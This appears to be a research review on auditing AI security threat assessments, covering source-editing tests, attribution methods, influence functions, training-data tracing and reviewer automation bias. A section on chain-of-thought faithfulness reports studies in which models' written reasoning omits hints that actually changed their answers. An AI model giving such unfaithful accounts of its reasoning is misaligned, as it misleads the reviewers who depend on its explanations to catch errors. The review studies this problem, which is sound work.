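The edited entries raised the rate of change by 75 percentage points. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 66 to 84 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The organisation can also estimate the share of judgements, $d$, that depended on the cited entry. If those judgements always change after a relevant edit, and the rest change 5% of the time anyway, then

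$$0.80 = d + 0.05\,(1-d), \qquad d = \frac{0.75}{0.95} \approx 0.79$$

The knowledge base therefore affected most of the judgements. The 20 that stayed the same need a closer look, because the model may have relied on its weights, another entry may have contained the same rule, or the edit may have been too mild to matter. If the model relied on its weights, the citations in those 20 cases are misleading, even if they are all correct.

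Deleting V7, the kind of test that *ProvenAI* proposes, can give a different result from editing it, and both results can be right. A model may still report untested software after the deletion, which shows that it can find the weakness without the entry. The same model may drop the finding when V7 is edited to exclude in-house software, which shows that it follows the entry when the entry conflicts with its own judgement. An organisation that must apply a fixed standard should give more weight to the edit, because it wants the judgement to change whenever the standard does.

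A fine-tuned model has no entry in its prompt to edit, but the organisation can edit the scenario. For instance, it could replace the in-house team with a contractor and leave the lack of testing unchanged. If V7 then disappears from the answer, the model has learned the wrong cue. This test shows how the scenario affects the answer, but not whether the standard does. To test that, the organisation would have to rewrite the training examples and retrain the model.

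### Scoring every passage by its effect

The edit test needs someone to write a sensible edit for each entry. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, automated a related test based on deletion. Their software removes a random half, on average, of the sources in the prompt and calculates how probable the model's original answer is without them. It repeats this with different random selections, 32 times in their basic setting, and fits a simple formula to the results:

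$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed in the prompt and 0 if the software removed it, and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original answer. The left side converts that probability into log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. Because an answer usually depends on only a few sources, the scores are fitted with LASSO, which pushes small ones to zero.

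In an invented example with $b = -2$, the scores for the finding that V7 applies are 4.0 for the entry V7, 1.0 for M4 and 0.1 for V8. With all three entries in the prompt, the log-odds are 3.1 and the finding has a probability of 0.96. Without V7, the log-odds are −0.9 and the probability is 0.29, so the finding depended heavily on the entry the model cited. If V8 had the high score instead, a citation of V7 would look suspicious.

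In tests on question answering and summaries, 32 removals were enough to match or beat the other methods that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried, including measures of the model's internal attention. The method takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer, which is practical for a sample of important judgements. The software also needs the probability of the original answer under each shortened prompt, which an organisation can always compute for a model it runs itself.

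Scores become hard to interpret when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the standard defines V7 in a table and again in an appendix. The log-odds are 3 if either copy is in the prompt and −2 if neither is. Removing either copy alone changes nothing, so a simple deletion test would score both at zero. Fitting the formula to all four combinations (and ignoring LASSO's small adjustment) gives each copy a score of 2.5, half of what a single copy would get. The two scores correctly add up to 5, but each wrongly implies that removing only that copy would lower the log-odds by 2.5.

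Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected this problem, and *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured it in long documents. When the prompt contained a duplicate of the main passage, ContextCite gave that passage about a third of the score it gave comparable passages with no duplicate. All the copies together scored about as much as one unduplicated passage.

The researchers also covered passages directly. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when they covered only the main passage but not when they covered every copy. A reviewer who tested only the main passage would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the fact in the document. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 answers per model, but the effect was large in every model.

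The remedy is to remove all copies of a fact together. Yuan and colleagues' software for finding copies missed around half of the pages that contained them, but an organisation with a short table can list its duplicates by hand. Even then, the test shows only that the judgement depended on the definition, not whether the model used the table or the appendix. Shapley values, which average a passage's effect over every order in which it could join the prompt, couldn't show this either, because they would split the credit equally between the two. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values are feasible only for a small number of documents.

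The model's weights can also contain the information in a source, and removing the source from the prompt doesn't remove that information from the weights. If the weights already encode that untested software is risky, V7 may get a low score even though it fully supports the finding.

An entry can also score low because of the order of the answer. The software scores each statement with the earlier part of the answer already in place. If the model writes "V7" and then infers M4 from it, the entry for V7 may get little credit for M4, even though it led the model to write "V7".

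### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Both RAG and fine-tuned models can also generate explanations of their judgements. Many current models generate a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before they answer. This text would be very useful to a reviewer if it reliably included whatever influenced the judgement.

Chen and other researchers at Anthropic (2025, not the CyberThreat-Eval team) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful.

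Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using 498 questions, each paired with six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The reasoning did so in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to this rate.

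The models acknowledged the hint about an earlier answer least often, in 36% of cases. This is a problem for threat assessments because the files often contain earlier opinions. If the notes on the log-in application record that last year's assessor chose V8, the model may choose V8 again and explain the choice only in terms of access control.

These rates are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different judging standard and updates to the model may explain the gap. The rates also depended heavily on the judge. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 54% of cases, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models found one in 97%.

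The reasoning also contains information that the final answer leaves out. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint and searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to it. Such words appeared only in the reasoning in 55% of cases, and in neither text in 12%. The search was crude because a word like "consistent" counted as acknowledging the hint about an earlier answer, whatever the model meant by it. Still, an organisation that keeps only the final answer will lose much of the evidence a reviewer needs.

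*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, an earlier assessor's note might prompt the model to look again at access control and find a real weakness there. Reasoning that described the weakness but not the note would be incomplete, but the weakness could still have decided the answer.

### Does fine-tuning make explanations less faithful?

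Fine-tuning might weaken the link between a model's reasons and its answers. If the training examples contain an expert's answer and a written justification, the loss falls when the model imitates both, whether or not it uses the justification to produce the answer. If the expert wrote the justification after deciding, the model would be trained to do the same.

Lobo and colleagues studied the question in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) with three tests that an organisation could run on its own model before and after fine-tuning. The first cuts the reasoning short after each step and asks for an answer. If the answer is already fixed after the first step, the later steps probably didn't affect it. The second replaces steps with filler such as "(...)". If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on what those steps contained. The third paraphrases the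 last steps, which should leave the answer unchanged if the model was using their meaning.

Fine-tuning specifically for faithful reasoning has had mixed results. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some ways of choosing the training examples made GPT-3.5's explanations more faithful but Llama-3-8B's less faithful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, faithfulness rose while accuracy fell by about 20%. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither involved threat assessments. They are a reason to test a fine-tuned model's explanations, but not to assume that fine-tuning has made them less faithful.

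### Can a reviewer use an unfaithful explanation?

A reviewer may not need to know how the model reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for a single, isolated decision, whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. A faithful explanation may be too long or technical to check. Even an explanation that misdescribes the model's reasoning can point to evidence that shows whether the answer is correct.

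This is a good reply for findings such as V7. If the explanation cites the entry and the scenario's line about missing tests, the reviewer can read both and decide whether the entry applies. The argument is equally valid if the model wrote it after making the judgement. People often accept an expert's written reasons in the same way, without knowing what first made the expert suspicious.

The reply is weaker when there are good arguments for more than one answer. A reviewer might find equally good cases for rating an attack's feasibility as medium and as high. If the model chose "medium" because of a remark in the file and then wrote the case for it, checking that case won't reveal the remark's influence. The reviewer would also have to see the case for "high", or rerun the assessment without the remark. The same problem applies to the link between M4 and V7 if the standard doesn't state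 it.

Faithfulness also matters more when the organisation is deciding how far to trust the model on the next system. *In Search of Verifiability* accepts that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a model can do. If the reviewer confirms that V7 applies to the log-in application, the organisation can defend that finding under the standard, however the model arrived at it. But it can't assume that the model will apply V7 correctly to an application nobody has reviewed.

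## Can a fine-tuned model's judgement be traced to its training data?

A fine-tuned model can answer "M4 through V7" with no entry from the standard in its prompt, so a reviewer has nothing there to edit or delete. The judgement must have come from the model's training. If a reviewer could trace it to particular past assessments, fine-tuning would lose its main disadvantage. Researchers have tried to trace answers by calculating which training examples affected them, searching the training data for matching text, and teaching the model to name the document it learned from.

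### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an answer would change if one example had been missing from the training data. The direct test is to remove the example, train again and compare the answers. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) argues for a similarly direct approach, which is to fine-tune the model and observe how its outputs change. But the Italian archive had 648 training samples, so checking each one would take 648 more training runs. Influence functions replace those runs with a calculation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a formula that, in shorter notation, is

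$$\text{influence} = g_{\text{new}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_{\text{past}}$$

Here "past" stands for a training example, such as the invented badge-reader case, and "new" stands for the single sign-on scenario with the answer "M4 through V7". The software calculates every term from the trained weights and the loss, which is low when the model gives an answer a high probability.

- $g_{\text{past}}$ is the gradient for the badge-reader case. It has one number per weight, showing how the loss on that case would change if the weight rose slightly.
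- $g_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient for the new case. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the badge-reader case also made the new answer more probable.
- $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because a single example can move the weights further there.

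Dividing the score by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on the new answer would rise without the past case. Suppose the badge-reader case scores 12. Removing it from 648 examples would raise the loss by about 0.019 and lower the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.88. If the archive had 40 such cases, each scoring 12, removing all of them would raise the loss by about 0.74 and lower the probability to 0.43. The answer would then depend heavily on the group, even though removing any one case would barely change it. The estimate for the whole group is rough, because the formula becomes less accurate as more examples are removed.

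The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or 16 quintillion entries for a model with four billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

In the test closest to a threat assessment, Yu, Wang and colleagues (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on made-up rules for sorting objects into queues. A single attribute, such as whether a vehicle had stalled, decided the queue, much as the lack of testing decides V7. Because the rules were made up, the researchers knew which documents had taught each one. If 50 documents taught a rule, they counted how many of those 50 were among the 50 highest-scoring documents.

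The standard gradient-based methods, a family that includes influence functions, each found at most 32% of the right documents. Keyword search did well because each rule had distinctive words.

Part of the problem is that the usual loss has a tiny gradient wherever the model is already confident. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}$$

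where the log-odds loss is $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. When "V7" has a probability of 0.90, the usual gradient is only a tenth of the log-odds gradient. The lesson that the model learned best therefore leaves the faintest trace. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and scored each document by its few most influential tokens. Averaged over all their tests, this raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method, although the sorting rules remained harder than a simpler task.

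That is a large improvement, but an organisation would have to decide how many tokens to count without knowing which of its past cases are the right ones. The experiments also used one-token answers, which are close to a code like V7 but not to a written justification.

### Does removing an influential example change the answer?

A high influence score should mean that removing the example would change the model's behaviour. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open models. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines questions that have no answer. Then they took 2.5% of the examples from either end of the ranking, deleted them or doubled their weight, and retrained. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some were the opposite of what the ranking predicted.

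When the researchers instead rewrote the answers in the selected examples, the models changed as intended, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. The scores had identified examples that mattered but hadn't reliably predicted the effect of removing them, which is the purpose of the formula. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also reports poor results and attributes them to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and a mismatch between changes in the weights and changes in behaviour.

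Calculating each training example's influence exactly works much better than approximating it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does this by working backwards through every step of a training run. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, then retrained it without a random 1% of the training data. Their predictions of the retrained model's losses on test questions had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses, while two leading approximate methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more data.

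Tracing one answer this way takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. That would be impractical for a large model's original training, but fine-tuning on a few hundred assessments takes little computation, so an organisation could trace a disputed judgement. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to trace many answers by measuring combinations of them together, but this was tested only on small models.

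The organisation has to prepare for exact tracing before it trains the model. It must control the whole run, including the order of the examples and every random choice, and may have to adjust the procedure so that small changes in the data have predictable effects. Otherwise, as Ilyas and Engstrom explain, retraining on the same data can produce a different model. An influence estimate would then describe the average model that such training produces rather than the one that assessed the log-in application.

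Customers of a closed model can't do any of this, because the calculation needs the weights. The Italian company had its training examples, but OpenAI held the weights of the fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Even with an open model, the trace usually covers only the fine-tuning data. If the model had already learned from the web that untested software is dangerous, no past assessment in the archive would account for it.

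### What would the reviewer see?

Suppose everything works. Beside "M4 through V7", the reviewer might see this list, with invented cases and scores:

| Past case | Experts' answer | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Badge-reader program, live without a trial | M4 through V7 | 12 |
| In-house payroll tool, no release tests | M4 through V7 | 9 |
| In-house log-in page, shared passwords | M1 through V8 | −7 |

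The first two cases made the answer more probable, and the third made it less probable. This is evidence about what caused the judgement, which a list of similar cases can't provide, but it isn't a reason for the judgement. The scores don't show whether the payroll tool mattered because nobody had tested it or because an in-house team had built it. They also don't show that V7 applies under the standard, since the experts may have got the payroll case wrong.

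The list is more useful for finding mistakes in the archive. If most of the influential cases mention an in-house team and few mention missing tests, the organisation should suspect that the model has learned a shortcut. If an influential case has the wrong code, the organisation should correct it.

Even this use requires some caution. Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts, such as the capital of France, in small models they had trained on Wikipedia. Only 19% of the ten most influential sentences for each fact mentioned both parts of it, such as France and Paris, while 66% mentioned only one. The corresponding list for V7 could be full of past cases that involve log-in systems but not testing.

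Different methods can also produce different lists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. An organisation should therefore choose its method before seeing the results.

### Searching for matching text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace for OLMo, a family of models whose full training data is public. It matches text rather than calculating influence. It finds the longest pieces of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the rarest ones. For each piece, it retrieves up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

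The largest OLMo model had 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, and a search took 4.5 seconds on average. The system ran on a 64-processor machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and needed no graphics chips. GPT-4o gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Searching the training data doesn't require the model's weights, so an organisation could search its own archive even if it had fine-tuned a closed model. An ordinary search program would be enough for fewer than a thousand examples. The organisation couldn't search the data used in the closed model's original training.

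For the log-in application, the phrase "V7, untested software applications" would match every past case with that code. If there were 60, OLMoTrace would retrieve ten at random and put the ones with the most similar wording first. The badge-reader case might not be among them. The retrieved cases could help the reviewer judge whether the answer is consistent with earlier decisions, but they would not be evidence that any of those decisions affected it. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the answer, or as citations for it.

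Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, so on passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points below a competing method at ranking the true source. A threat assessment's codes would still match, but a reworded explanation might not.

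### Training the model to name its source

A model can also learn to cite its training data from memory. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) inserted an identifier into each of 100,000 documents about fictional people and trained a small model (1.1 billion parameters) on them. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and give the identifier of the source. The fine-tuning covered only half of the documents, and the test questions came from the other half.

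The best setup put the identifier after every sentence. When the model answered correctly, its first choice of identifier was right 47% of the time. This fell to 40% when the identifiers were random numbers instead of being made from people's names. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and worsened the model's general language ability. Putting the identifier only at the end of each document worked only if the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it.

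Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried this on realistic documents. They compared simply adding a title to each document with a fuller method that also trained the model on generated questions linking facts to titles. These are the shares of citations that were correct for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model:

| Source of the documents | Titles only | Titles and generated questions |
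|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24% | 31% |
| General web pages | 9% | 29% |
| Scientific papers | 2% | 33% |
| New fictional documents | 2% | 24% |

The generated text contained about seven times as many tokens as the original documents, yet at most a third of the citations were correct. Larger models did better, so a current large model might do better still, but this accuracy is much too low for an audit.

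In a separate test on the fictional documents, the model named the right title 95% of the time when shown the full document, but only 54% when given a question and its own answer. A reviewer needs the model to do the second task, because an audit traces a conclusion back to its source.

With this training, the answer to the log-in case might read "M4 through V7, see case 114". The reviewer could open case 114 and compare the two systems, which is an advantage over a bare code. But the model produces the case number from the same weights as the judgement, and a plausible number doesn't prove that the case affected the answer. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in only one document, so a correct identifier also showed where the model had learned it. An archive, however, may have dozens of cases with V7, and the model could name any of them.

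### What a fine-tuned model offers without tracing

An auditor can still learn a good deal about a fine-tuned model without tracing its answers. If the organisation keeps the weights, the model stays as it was when tested. A RAG system can be frozen too, but the organisation must also keep the retriever, the index and the knowledge base.

The organisation can also restrict the model to a fixed set of labels. SecureBERT, the small classifier in the ATT&CK test, gave a probability to each of 14 tactics and couldn't output any other label. A similar classifier for the Italian standard would score every threat in the table, including those it didn't report. If it rejected M1 with a score of 0.45, just below a threshold of 0.5, the reviewer would know to look at M1 again. This is a considerable advantage over a RAG system whose retriever never found M1.

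These scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that findings with a score of about 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. To check this, the organisation can sort test findings into groups by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of findings in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that were right and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average score. Suppose 100 findings have an average score of 0.9 and 70 are right, while another 100 have an average score of 0.6 and 55 are right. The error is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$. The more confident findings are the less trustworthy part of the system's scoring, so the organisation should correct those scores before using them to decide which findings need review.

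A fine-tuned model can also have a known test record, as the Italian one does. Fine-tuning is not the only way to get these benefits, but a single model with fixed labels is simpler to test than a system with several changing parts.

### Can testing the system replace explaining each judgement?

People rely on many things they have tested but can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. A building inspector checks whether a smoke alarm goes off when it should, without asking why it went off in a particular test. On this view, an organisation should measure how often the model is right under realistic conditions, set an acceptable error rate, and monitor the model in use. A convincing explanation of each answer would add little and could lead reviewers to accept wrong answers.

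This argument works well for frequent decisions whose results soon become known, but threat assessments rarely provide such results. Researchers in a drug trial can count how many patients recover, whereas a threat exists under the Italian definition even if nobody carries it out. V7 may have been the right finding even if nobody attacks the log-in application. Researchers therefore test the model against expert opinion, and Esposito and colleagues accept that experts can disagree and that risk analysis has "no universal" ground truth. A good test record shows that the model agrees with certain experts, who may share blind spots.

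Rare cases are also difficult to test. The Italian test set covered only 58 scenarios. Even if a model made no errors on 58 independent scenarios, its true error rate could be as high as 5%, because

$$(1 - 0.05)^{58} \approx 0.05$$

so a model with that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 scenarios without an error. A vulnerability that occurs in 1% of scenarios would be missing from a random set of 58 more than half the time. The overall score would then contain no information about how the model handles it.

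A test record applies only to conditions like those in the test, so the Italian one is a poor guide to the model's performance on another company's systems or on new technology. If the standard changes, the model may also need retraining. Partly because tests cover only some conditions, other safety-critical fields don't rely on test results alone. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, for instance, developers of the most critical aircraft software must trace its requirements through to the code and the tests. A fine-tuned model's judgement can't be traced to the text of V7 in a comparable way.

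The argument is weakest when someone disputes a single decision. If the programmers object that their log-in application doesn't have V7, because they tested its components separately, they need to know what the standard counts as testing and whether their work met that definition. The model's accuracy on other systems doesn't answer either question.

A reviewer can answer these questions without tracing the model's judgement, by reading the entry for V7 and comparing it with the facts. The organisation can then defend the decision, but the reasons come from the reviewer. The fine-tuned model has only flagged where to look, and the reviewer has to do the part of the assessment that the programmers disputed.

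## Do source links help reviewers catch errors?

With RAG, a reviewer can read the entry for V7 beside the finding that cites it, but will catch an error only by opening the entry and noticing that it doesn't fit. In studies, mostly of members of the public answering questions or checking facts, people seldom opened links, but those who read source passages caught more errors than those who read a model's explanation.

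### How often people open the sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions that few people could answer from memory. Each question came with an answer from an invented model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Half of the answers included three links to real, relevant web pages. Participants opened at least one link for about a quarter of those answers, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. They were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong (22% to 28%) than when it was right (25% to 28%).

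Other studies found even less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants put their own questions to a chatbot. They hovered over a citation, which showed its web address, for only 10% of the answers that had one. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest click rate of the systems tested, at about 12%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written summary. That last figure is a poor guide to an audit, because casual searchers have much less reason to check sources than a security reviewer does.

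Participants in a study by Ding and colleagues trusted answers more when they came with citations, even though they rarely looked at the citations. On average, they rated answers 7.7 out of 10 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Some participants received random citations, taken from other people's questions. In the study's regression, a citation added 0.39 points to the rating, but 0.27 less if it was random, so an irrelevant citation still added about 0.1. These effects are small, and the study measured trust, not whether anyone caught an error. But they suggest that a citation can make a finding look safer even when nobody has checked it.

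People check evidence far more when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents in the same window as a model's verdict on a claim. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims, and three opened none. Convenience may not explain all of the difference from Kim's study, because these participants knew they were checking facts and had to decide each time whether to use the model's verdict. They still used the verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right.

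Written explanations made participants less likely to open every document. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. An organisation that wants its reviewers to read V7 should therefore display the entry's text beside the finding, and perhaps hide the model's explanation until they have read it.

### Source passages or explanations?

Kim's experiment also shows how links and explanations affected people's answers:

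| What Theta's answer included | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped modestly in both cases, but participants with links alone still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. Among all participants with links, those who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Part of this gap may exist because careful people click more.

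Participants often missed even plain contradictions. In one answer, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong explanations that contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of the wrong explanations that were consistent.

An older experiment shows how average accuracy can hide this problem. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to fool readers. Participants were right 74% of the time with a ChatGPT explanation and 73% with ten Wikipedia passages, but they took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. When the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time,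 while on the same claims people with passages scored 54% and people with no help scored 49%. People shown both the passages and the explanation scored 43%, so adding the sources didn't undo the harm. The groups of 16 people were too small to establish the exact size of these gaps.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles an audit. Its 162 participants each checked 15 facts that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and the third had a written explanation of the answer. The same model generated the answers and the explanations, but the researchers told participants that a different AI wrote the explanations.

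Irons and colleagues show the share of errors that each group caught in a chart, without exact percentages. Two figures that they do state are enough to estimate it: overall accuracy, $C$, and the share of answers that participants accepted, $A$. Accepted correct answers count towards both $A$ and $C$, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves

$$\text{share of errors caught} = 1 - \frac{A - C + 0.3}{0.6}$$

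| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Errors caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The three groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the group with explanations caught only about half as many errors as the group with passages. Its overall accuracy was similar because it accepted nearly all the correct answers. An organisation that compared only overall accuracy would probably choose explanations because they were fastest, and would lose much of the benefit of the review.

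These figures cover only people who looked at the material, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened it. They also told the model to justify its answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, participants did best with the full text rather than passages. "M4 through V7" is such an answer, because a reviewer needs both entries and the scenario to judge it.

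### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by accepting V8 for software whose real weakness is V7. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a reviewer might never consider M1 because the model reported only M4.

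Reviewers let errors through partly because correcting them takes effort. The safety report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when the fix took extra work. Many review forms probably discourage corrections in the same way, because approving a finding takes one click while rejecting it requires a written reason. Some people also avoid the work of checking. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who highly trusted a chatbot used the chatbot itself for verification instead of comparing several sources.

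Showing counter-evidence can help people when an explanation is wrong, but it can also make them less accurate when the explanation is right. Si and colleagues gave one group two ChatGPT arguments for each claim, one for it and one against. On claims where the ordinary explanation was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 56%. Where it was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, partly because ChatGPT could invent a convincing argument for the wrong side. If reviewers of 100 findings with 15 errors did the same, they would catch about three more errors and wrongly reject about twelve more correct findings. That is worth doing only if a missed error does roughly four times as much harm as a needless rejection, and in safety-critical work it may well do more.

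Another remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, which also includes delaying the machine's answer or prompting people to consider alternatives. It doesn't fully protect reviewers from bad advice. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and they had initial estimates to compare with an AI's advice. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

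Wrong AI advice overturned an expert's right judgement in 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the chance that wrong advice overturns a right judgement must be higher than 7%. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Reviewers may also check a more accurate model less carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes 15 errors in 100 findings and careful reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving three. If a better model makes five errors but reviewers relax and catch 40%, three errors still remain.

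### Do security analysts behave differently?

Most of these participants had no expertise in the subject and nothing at stake, so the results are probably too pessimistic for professional reviewers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets from the US military academy at West Point with similar members of the public on a target-identification task, and found that the cadets were less prone to the bias. Their training may be the reason, but the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

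The few studies of security staff are less reassuring. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with an AI's recommendation. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% when they could see what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional rationale. The novices tended to over-trust the written rationales, while the professionals preferred explanations they could probe.

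This was a small test by an employee of Palo Alto Networks, a company that sells security software. None of the four displays showed source passages, so the test didn't directly measure whether citations help. The results suggest that people judge better when they can test a recommendation than when they just read a defence of it.

Experts also don't seem able to recognise false material just by reading it. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a test in which ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake threat reports as real ones. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as linked items, over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. The first test had too few participants for a firm conclusion, but it is a reason to check the source rather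 than rely on an expert's sense of what sounds right.

Practitioners are aware of the risk. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch for and respond to attacks. These practitioners worried that relying on language models would make them miss real attacks, a different problem from the false alarms that security teams have long complained about. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in one such centre, an analyst wanted to see how the assistant had reached its conclusions before trusting it more. Yet analysts there came to expect its help with routine work, and when it went offline, three of them asked when it would be back.

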